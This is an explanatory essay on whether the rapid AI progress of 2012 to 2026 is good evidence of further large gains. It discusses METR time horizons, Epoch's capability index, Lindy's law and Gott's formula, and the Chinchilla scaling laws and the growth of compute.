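# Whether a decade of rapid AI progress is good evidence of further large gains

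## What has improved, and what the past is supposed to show

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable since about 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts using examples, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. In 2019 the best language models could barely write a coherent paragraph, but by 2026 they could often finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a full working day.

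Many people infer from this run of progress that large gains will continue. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a single chart of AI progress has presumably persuaded people of future investment returns, and has also helped campaigners who want AI development to slow down. In The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reporter who visited the chart's makers wrote that it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the world's stock market. Judging the inference requires some knowledge of how AI systems are built and measured.

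### How developers make a model, and how they test it

Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) starts with pretraining. Developers split a huge body of text and code into short pieces called tokens and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 3 for 0.05. An algorithm then nudges the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) is the model's training compute. Although the goal is only to predict text, predicting the next line of a proof or a program well takes a good deal of mathematics or programming.

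Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is not enough to make it good at solving problems, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts (for example, by running code against tests or comparing an answer with the known one), and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Since late 2024, developers have used this method to produce reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, notes that progress sped up at roughly the time these models appeared. The method works best where a machine can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that this is true of coding and mathematics but not of choosing a new research direction.

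Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark only registers progress within a limited range. If it is too hard, every model scores near zero (or near 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test), and if it is too easy, every model scores near 100% and the benchmark is "saturated". Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The scores therefore form many short trends that don't connect into a long one. Second Thoughts' blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013, who might have estimated the scores for 2015 but could not have predicted from them that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

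### Two measures that span many years

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, dealt with this by measuring tasks in human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the result, called the time horizon. METR pays experienced professionals to do each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable times, an expert's value stands in; Nguyen and Fithian put this at 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite. METR then runs each model about six times on every task. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

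$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success and $t$ is the human time for the task. More capable models have a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $t$ in minutes, a model with $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 0.8$ has a 50% horizon of 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of just under 10 minutes.

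A time horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long it works, and models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also mostly well-defined software problems with automatic scoring, so the horizon for messier work may be much shorter.

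Epoch took another route with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model $m$ has one capability number $C_m$, that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

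where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the numbers that best reproduce the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Overlap is what holds the scale together. If one model has taken only an easy test and another only a hard one, a third model that took both lets Epoch place the first two on the same line.

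In the paper's units, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, they would score about 23% and 88%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch rescales them for the published index, where the two models score about 126 and 150.

Neither method uses a model's release date in the fit, so the steady growth on both charts comes from the data and was not built in by researchers. The two measures also agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues could predict time horizons from their capability scores with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). This agreement is a reason to trust the measurements, but it adds much less to the case for further growth, since both charts largely describe the same progress by the same models.

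### The record in brief

The horizons below for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates METR (2026) published with version 1.1 of its task suite. The rounded figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for GPT-2 comes from Second Thoughts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which is a lower bound at the edge of what METR's suite could measure.

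| Date | System | Landmark | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | Cut the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest to about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up | – | – |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 | – | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Wrote passable paragraphs, with effort | about 2 seconds | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
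| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI's first full reasoning model | about 40 minutes | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | | 214 minutes | 150 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | about 12 hours | – |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | | at least 16 hours | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | – | 166 |

These values are less exact than they look. METR's page still lists 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in one place, a figure from before the larger task suite, and in March 2026 METR corrected a fitting error that had affected its measurements. Epoch's values also shift slightly between editions. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 around the model's launch, while Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166. By November 2026 the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had passed it on the index, although Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at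 real work?* (2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

None of these corrections changes the broad picture. From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon grew by a factor of almost 30,000, or about fifteen doublings in seven years.

### Three predictions that people run together

People who expect further gains because of this record can mean quite different things. The most modest prediction is that AI will improve at all, which comes true if next year's best model beats this year's by any margin.

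A bolder prediction is that AI will improve at the same rate. For this prediction, the choice of scale matters. On the time horizon, it means that each doubling takes as long as the last, while on the ECI it means a gain of the same number of points each year. The two happen to agree, because each doubling of the 80% horizon has come with a gain of about five ECI points, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On an ordinary benchmark, the prediction must eventually fail whatever happens to AI, because no score can exceed 100%.

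Ho and colleagues make the most demanding kind of prediction, one that names a level and a date. Extending their trend for three years gives a capability score of about 4.4 in October 2028. That is above the score of the best model at the time of writing by three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They translate this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, and warn that the method does not account for what drives the trend.

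A forecast of this kind depends on the rate holding and on the measured results carrying over to what people care about. Readers often forget the second condition. METR's 2025 paper forecast that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. Second Thoughts describes how people retold this as a forecast of AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote ones) within five years. METR's paper had not measured most of what those workers do.

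The predictions are separate, so a person can accept one and reject another. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027 but still gives a median of three years to AGI. Naam, by contrast, allows that the charts may be narrowly right about benchmark tasks but denies that they describe AI's ability to do real research work. "Further large gains" means more than a slightly better model next year, but it doesn't imply a constant rate or a date. Another step as big as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would surely count.

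### How much the record can prove

Whether something is good evidence depends on how likely it would be if the conclusion were false. A wet pavement is good evidence of rain on most streets and poor evidence next to a lawn sprinkler. Statisticians express this with the likelihood ratio. For the question of AI progress it is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{past record} \mid \text{growth continues})}{P(\text{past record} \mid \text{growth is about to level off})}$$

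After seeing the record, someone should multiply their earlier odds of continued growth by this ratio. The odds stay the same if the ratio is 1, while a ratio of 100 should be enough to change almost anyone's view.

Suppose, in a made-up example loosely modelled on the time horizon, that the horizon has doubled fifteen times to reach 16 hours, with one measurement per doubling, and that the measurements lie exactly on an exponential curve. The doubling may continue, or the growth may follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is almost exponential at first and then flattens out below some ceiling $K$. A sigmoid with the same early growth gives $E/(1 + E/K)$ where the exponential gives $E$. If the ceiling is 160 hours, ten times the latest value, the sigmoid gives 14.5 hours instead of 16 for the latest model, and 7.6 hours instead of 8 for the model one doubling earlier. Before that, the two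 curves are nearly indistinguishable.

Such curves are harder to distinguish when measurement error is larger. The table gives the likelihood ratio for several ceilings, assuming independent errors that are typically about 30% in the first case and about a factor of two in the second.

| Ceiling of the sigmoid | Sigmoid's value for the latest model | Ratio with 30% errors | Ratio with twofold errors |
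|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 14.5 hours | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 32 hours | 10.7 hours | 5 | 1.3 |
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 180 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 1.8 hours | astronomically large | 17,000 |

With a ceiling of 160 hours and the smaller errors, someone who began at even odds should end up at about 52% for continued growth, so fifteen doublings in a row are almost no help in telling the exponential from the sigmoid. Yet ten doubling times later, the exponential would reach about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work, while the sigmoid would be just under 160 hours, or about four weeks.

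The record is strong evidence against a low ceiling that AI has already reached, as the bottom row shows. Anyone who expected horizons to stall at a few minutes, or at an hour or two, was wrong. The record is weaker evidence against ceilings at or somewhat above today's level, where the twofold column is probably more realistic. Timothy Lee notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours. The example also makes the two curves easier to tell apart by fixing the sigmoid's early growth in advance. A forecaster free to adjust that growth could bring them closer together.

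METR rejects a sigmoid fit for its own chart because it has seen no sign of slowing. That is a fair reason not to fit one, but a weak reason to think no ceiling is near, since a sigmoid well below its ceiling shows no visible slowing either. METR effectively concedes this when it adds that, with only the early part of such a curve to fit, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

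So confidence either way must come from something other than the shape of the curve. It can come from base rates. If three in four comparable runs of progress in other fields had continued, the starting odds would be 3 to 1, and a ratio of 1.1 would barely change them. Those starting odds depend on which runs count as comparable. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, held for more than 50 years, but people remember it partly because it lasted. Confidence can also come from knowledge of causes, such as whether the money and chips behind the growth can expand another tenfold, which no chart of past capabilities shows.

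The remaining source is recent data, because a sigmoid diverges from an exponential at the end of the record. In the 160-hour example, the latest point alone provides about three-quarters of what little evidence there is. Measurement has also been weakest for recent models. Only 31 tasks in METR's suite took people eight hours or more, and METR calls any reading above 16 hours unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so it matters more than another update in a long series normally would. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities still followed an exponential path, while models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. In the example, one more model measured at 128 hours, with a 30% error, would multiply the likelihood ratio by about twelve.

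## The view that a long run of progress is evidence in itself

The shape of the curve can't show where progress will level off, so some people base their confidence in further gains on the length of the run alone. On this view, a forecaster who has no idea why AI improves should still expect it to keep improving for a while, because a process that has lasted for years is unlikely to end just when someone asks about it. Scott Alexander makes this case at length in his blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026).

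Alexander criticizes the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He accepts that it is true, but argues that it is equally true of every growing trend on every date, so it gives no reason to expect growth to start slowing this year rather than in twenty years.

### The case for extending the line

Part of the case is that people have often predicted too early that a trend would level off. Alexander's examples are UN forecasts that falling birth rates would level off, energy forecasts that growth in solar power would, and a flattening curve that a team at Wharton fitted to METR's time horizons shortly before a new model overshot it. He grants that the airspeed record did level off. He picked the failed forecasts to make a point, so they show that such predictions can fail badly and repeatedly, but not how often they fail.

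Joel Becker, who works on time horizons at METR, writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that most people who now trust the trend began by distrusting it. They made their own guesses about what AI would do next, then noticed that a straight line on a logarithmic chart had done better. Becker says his post illustrates this intuition more than it supplies evidence for it. His account also draws on a selected group, because people who lost faith in straight lines after one gave a bad forecast would be less likely to describe themselves as believers.

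In a September 2025 post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, extended METR's trend and predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. METR's measurements for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview were imprecise, but they make it likely that the forecast held on METR's tasks. This was a modest test of the view that past progress is evidence of further progress, because eight hours was less than two doublings above METR's figure for GPT-5 at the time.

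Becker also thinks that AI's abilities in different fields improve at similar rates, even where their current levels are far apart. He cites his colleagues Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, who found that time horizons grew at very similar rates across several sets of tasks, including ones where models still did poorly, such as operating a computer by looking at the screen. He then assumes, as a starting point, that writing quality and research judgment also improve at about this pace, with a doubling every three to seven months. If he is right, the trend doesn't depend on unusual success in one field. But he also suspects that the tasks researchers measure have come to resemble the tasks developers train on, and that a more representative set would show slower progress. Both beliefs can be true only if the rates of improvement are only roughly similar across fields.

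There is also a more general reason to trust a trend over an explanation of it. An analyst who predicts AI progress from a list of its causes will leave out methods that haven't been invented yet. Obstacles are often visible years ahead, since anyone can estimate when training text will run short, but the ways around them mostly don't exist yet. Someone who in 2023 attributed progress to larger models and more text would have missed reasoning models, which appeared at the end of 2024. Such a list also tends to omit the incentive to find new methods. When a lot of money depends on continued progress, companies move people and funds to whatever is holding it back, and some of those people succeed. The trend already includes the effects of this effort, whereas the analyst's list includes only the methods invented so far.

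This is a good reason to give the trend some weight, and to doubt any forecast of a stall based only on a list of obstacles. It doesn't show how much weight the trend deserves, because people often have strong incentives to keep a trend going and don't always succeed. Governments, firms and workers in Spain all wanted the growth before 2008 to continue, but a forecaster who extended it would have been badly wrong about the next five years.

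### Lindy's law

Alexander uses Lindy's law to turn "a while" into a number. Under this law, a process whose workings are unknown will probably last about as long again as it already has. Alexander illustrates it with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should think the one that erupted recently is far more likely to erupt within the hour.

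The mathematics comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who published it in the journal *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Gott's principle is that an observer should likewise not assume they occupy a special moment in time. Suppose that a process has lasted $T$ years and will last $F$ more. The fraction of its life that has already passed is

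$$x = \frac{T}{T+F}$$

If the observer has arrived at a random moment, $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The process will last more than $t$ further years exactly when $x$ is smaller than $T/(T+t)$, and the chance that a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 falls below some value is that value. So

$$P(F > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, recalls coming to this idea on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. The formula gives a 50% chance that a process will continue for between one third and three times as long as it has already lasted. Gott therefore told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting at least another two years and eight months but less than 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

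Alexander applies the formula to AI with a start date of 2019, when most people say the era of scaling up language models began, though he calls that choice rather arbitrary. The trend is seven years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 7/9 (78%) chance that it lasts more than two further years and a 7/14 (50%) chance that it lasts more than seven further years.

The seven years that Alexander says to expect "on average" are the median, and the average is infinite. Very long futures are unlikely under the formula, but their probability shrinks so slowly with length that they make the average infinite. If every future longer than a century counts as exactly 100 years, the average is 19 years. With a cut-off at 1,000 years it is 35 years, and it keeps rising without limit as the cut-off rises. The formula therefore has no useful average, and only its probabilities are worth quoting. The infinite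 average is not a prediction that AI will improve for ever.

Random arrival is a rather strange foundation for a forecast about AI, and there is a better one. Imagine that a trend has some fixed chance of ending each year and that nobody knows what the chance is. If it were 50%, the trend would survive seven years less than 1% of the time. If it were 5%, the trend would survive about 70% of the time. Seven years of survival therefore favour the lower risk by about 90 to 1. Write $r$ for the rate at which such trends end, and treat every value of $r$ as equally plausible beforehand. Averaging over all of them gives

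$$P(F > t) = \frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-r(T+t)}\,dr}{\int_0^\infty e^{-rT}\,dr} = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

which is Gott's formula again. This is the clearest sense in which a long run can be evidence in itself: every year of survival makes a high risk of ending less believable. After seven years the chance of an end within the next year is one in eight, and after fourteen it is one in fifteen.

The derivation also assumes that the trend has the same risk of ending each year, however long it has lasted. That is reasonable for a process that some outside accident might stop at any time, but not for a sigmoid, which gets closer to its bend with each doubling because its ceiling is fixed.

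### The choice of a starting date

The formula's only input is the age of the trend, so its result depends entirely on the starting date chosen. The table applies the formula to four possible dates. Alexander mentions both 2017 and 2019, and METR's time horizons seem to have begun growing faster in 2024.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting ten more years |
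|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 14 years | 12.5% | 58% |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 (GPT-2) | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| 2024 (faster growth) | 2 years | 50% | 17% |

Counting from the founding of the field in the 1950s would give less than 3% for the next two years, even though funding for AI and interest in it have fallen sharply twice since then.

These dates make more sense as the starts of different processes, since at most one row could be right if they all marked the start of the same one. The 2012 row describes neural networks improving quickly at one thing after another, from recognising images to playing Go to writing, with no single measure that covers the whole period. The 2024 row describes a single measure growing unusually fast. If its growth fell back to the pre-2024 rate, the 2024 trend would be over while the 2012 trend carried on.

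Alexander's own wording favours the last row. In the geyser passage he says that the median wait before a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change. If the pace changed in 2024, that time should be counted from 2024, and the 22% becomes 50%. One could instead deny that the pace changed. Becker is sceptical that a new training method caused a real break, and notes that about 20 effective data points are too few to tell a break reliably from noise. When METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* fitted only the data from 2024 and 2025, the projected date for AI to manage month-long tasks was about two and a half years earlier than on the longer trend. A forecaster who uses the faster trend's slope, but the older starting date to estimate how long it will last, is taking the more favourable number from each trend.

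The 22% and 50% probabilities of a change of shape both include futures in which AI starts to improve faster than before, so the probability of a slowdown must be lower in each case.

### Why people ask about this trend now

Gott's argument works only for an observer whose timing has nothing to do with the process. He notes that a wedding guest can't use the formula to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guest came to see it begin. People who ask about AI trends in 2026 aren't observing at a random time either. They ask because AI has become impressive, and they would not be asking about a technology that had stalled at an early stage.

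How much this matters depends on when in a trend's life it attracts attention. Fads usually draw their largest audience late, close to their peak. Suppose people only ask how long a trend will last after its midpoint, so $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between one half and 1. For a seven-year-old trend, the chance of an end within two years then rises from 22% to 44%, and the trend can't last more than seven further years. If people only ask during the first half, the chance of an end within two years drops to zero, since at least seven more years must follow. Both versions use the same age and the same reasoning as Gott's. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for AI, so the 22% is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests.

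In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott reports a test of his formula on the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the day his *Nature* paper appeared. His 95% range for their remaining time in office was correct in 295 of the 312 settled cases, or 94.55%. Of the 44 New York plays and musicals then running, 40 had closed, and the range was correct for all 40. The formula did well in these tests, but its range is very wide, from 1/39 of the past duration to 39 times it. For an AI trend that began in 2019, the range for the remaining time would be about two months to 273 years.

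### What changes once something is known

The physicist Carlton Caves objected that even these successes don't support a forecast about a single case. In a group of processes caught at random moments, about half will be in the first half of their lives, and this is true almost by definition. A forecaster who knows the age of one particular process is in a different position. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that the right forecast then depends only on what the forecaster believed beforehand about how long such processes last. The forecaster crosses out the lifetimes that are now too short and rescales the rest. If $\Pi(s)$ is the prior probability of lasting at least $s$ years, then

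$$P(F > t) = \frac{\Pi(T+t)}{\Pi(T)}$$

This equals Gott's formula for every age only if $\Pi(s)$ is proportional to $1/s$. That amounts to having no idea whether such processes typically last days or millennia, and is equivalent to treating every rate of ending as equally plausible.

To make the point, Caves listed 24 dogs in 1999 that belonged to people in his university department, and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. Gott's formula gives each of them an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet. Gott replied that the formula holds for a random dog, or for all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't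 help anyone estimate how long a particular old dog will live.

Gott's formula estimates how much longer something will last from its age alone. Nobody has a table of lifetimes for technologies like AI, but people do know something about what drives the trend, and even partial knowledge can make the formula obsolete. Gott's own figures for Bill Clinton's presidency show this. In May 1993 Clinton had been in office for 127 days, and the formula gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 further days. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. The rules on elections and term limits, together with rates of death and resignation, gave 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton stayed in office for another 2,795 days. All three ranges were correct, but a forecaster who knew about term limits had no reason to use the first.

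Alexander agrees in principle. He reserves Lindy's law for "conditions of true ignorance" and says the best forecast comes from understanding the process. He also lists things forecasters know about AI, such as how data centres work and what they cost. He reports that those who model the process in detail expect scaling to continue at its current rate for another few years and are unsure what happens after that. Caves says the formula doesn't apply when there is a time scale like this. A forecaster who accepted that estimate should put the chance of an end within two years below 22%, and might well put the chance of ten more years below 41%.

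*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly advises against extending METR's trend lines much past tasks of one working month, because AI may by then be speeding up AI research, while growth in computing power may slow around 2030. One working month is less than four doublings above the 16-hour time horizon measured in spring 2026.

Lindy's law still applies to the part of the process that nobody understands. Alexander asks why scaling laws (the fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power) work at all, and whether they might stop working. Several years without a failure give some reassurance that they will keep working, but much less that money or electricity won't run out, because growth uses those up.

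### Who owes a reason

Alexander's conclusion doesn't require a claim as strong as the 22% figure. He argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should offer a model of the process, including the growth of data centres and the pace of improvement in methods, and say where existing models are wrong. If they treat AI as a black box instead, he thinks they should explain why Lindy's law isn't their default.

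The first demand is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on Gott's formula. A sceptic who says that AI will stall next year has to name something that will run out or break at about that time, because a ceiling on progress doesn't by itself show when progress will stop. The second demand is weaker, because the law's estimate changes so much with the starting date that a sceptic can reasonably decline to use it. A sceptic who says only that the end might come at any time doesn't owe a reason of this kind.

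People who predict that growth will reach a particular level by a particular year also have to justify their forecast. By Lindy's law, a trend that began in 2019 is more likely than not to end within the next ten years, so the law doesn't support a forecast that needs another decade of steady growth. It gives more support to the three-year extension by Ho and colleagues. The trend was about six years old when they published their forecast, which implies roughly a two-in-three chance that it would last the full three years.

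A participant in the forum discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects that a trend needs an explanation before anyone extends it. If the trend continued, an accelerating car would eventually exceed the speed of light, and a fast-growing company would eventually account for the whole world economy. People reject these forecasts because they know what will stop the trend. The objection is decisive against extending a trend indefinitely but much weaker over short periods, since a car that has been accelerating for seven seconds may very well accelerate for another two.

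AI progress would matter even if the trend continued for only a short time. At the average pace since GPT-2, two more years would multiply the time horizon by almost 20, from 16 hours to nearly two months of full-time work.

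## The view that progress will continue because its causes will

Anyone who knows what drives a trend can forecast it better than someone who knows only how long it has lasted, and the main drivers of AI progress are well known. Developers have trained models with more computing power, found better ways to train them, and since late 2024 used much more computing power to produce each answer. This work depends on researchers and a great deal of money. On the causal view, capability has risen because these inputs have grown, and it should keep rising because they are still growing.

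Researchers can check this argument one step at a time, which they can't do with Lindy's law. Some steps are much better supported than others.

### What the scaling law predicts

The best-tested step leads from the size of a training run to the model's loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. The results fit this scaling law:

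$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on text the model hasn't seen, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because many different words could follow "She opened the". The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, while the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. With an exponent of 0.35, each doubling of $N$ cuts the second term by about a fifth, so each further cut of the same size requires a larger increase in $N$.

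Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. The loss is lowest when

$$\frac{aA}{N^{a}} = \frac{bB}{D^{b}}$$

which is the point where 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would help equally. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase both at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by building Chinchilla, a model with the same training compute as the earlier Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a chart of past models, because the researchers predicted the result of a deliberate change. Developers now often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a smaller model is cheaper to run.

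The numbers in the 2022 formula have not lasted as well as the advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The margin of error it gave was so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. The two versions are:

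$$L_{2022} = 1.6934 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.2849}}$$

$$L_{2024} = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

The old values imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts Chinchilla's own design, and the new ones imply about 20. The two sets of values also give different predictions for large models.

| Model | Loss, 2022 values | Loss, 2024 values |
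|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Infinite model and data ($E$) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two versions agree on the small model. The model in the third row uses 100 times Chinchilla's training compute, and the 2022 values give it a loss of 1.81. If the 2024 values are right, no amount of compute could bring the loss down that far.

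Better fitting doesn't solve this problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for every version of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest run in the data, the most and least optimistic differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute required for the same loss. Some of this gap came from poor optimisation, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75. The scaling law is therefore good evidence that a somewhat larger training run will lower the loss, but poor evidence of how much a run hundreds of times larger would lower it.

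### From loss to abilities

By the 2024 values, Chinchilla was within 0.16 of the lowest possible loss, yet it could do very little of what models do in 2026. The formula has no term for abilities, and a small, smooth fall in loss can come with a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who knew a model's loss in advance would still not know which of these success rates it would have.

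Some tasks are even less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which results follow no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, but also one that loss tracks capability among models pretrained on the same data, even when they differ in size and design. However, developers keep changing their data, so loss is less useful for comparing one generation of models with the next.

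The relationship is steadier when researchers average over many tasks. Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that shared the same methods and data, and found that their capability score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The slope $k$ was about 0.17, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. The term $b$ stands for the quality of the methods. The score rose by 1.05 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which would have taken roughly 500 times the compute if methods had not improved. A forecaster can reasonably expect more compute to raise average capability, but can't tell from the scaling law which abilities will appear next.

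### How fast compute has grown

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, more than 800 times as much.

Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of this growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and AI chips' performance per dollar by about 1.5, which together multiply training compute by roughly five a year. Some of the extra spending paid for longer training runs, since Epoch AI finds that the time spent training frontier models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year.

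The compute a model uses to answer is a newer input. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best one. If a checker can recognise a correct solution, a model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it with 50 independent attempts. The first reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Since they appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

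Running a model, unlike training it, costs money with every answer, so growth in the compute used for it depends on chips and on how efficiently they run models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### How much better methods have added

Researchers define algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If that amount falls to a third in a year, efficiency has tripled. The term is slightly misleading because most estimates also count gains from better training data.

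*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) gives the most widely used estimate, a gain in pretraining of about 3× a year between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues got about 6× a year from their capability scores, with results from 1× to 50× depending on which models they used to set the slope $k$. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, got 16× or 60× a year, depending on how the results are averaged.

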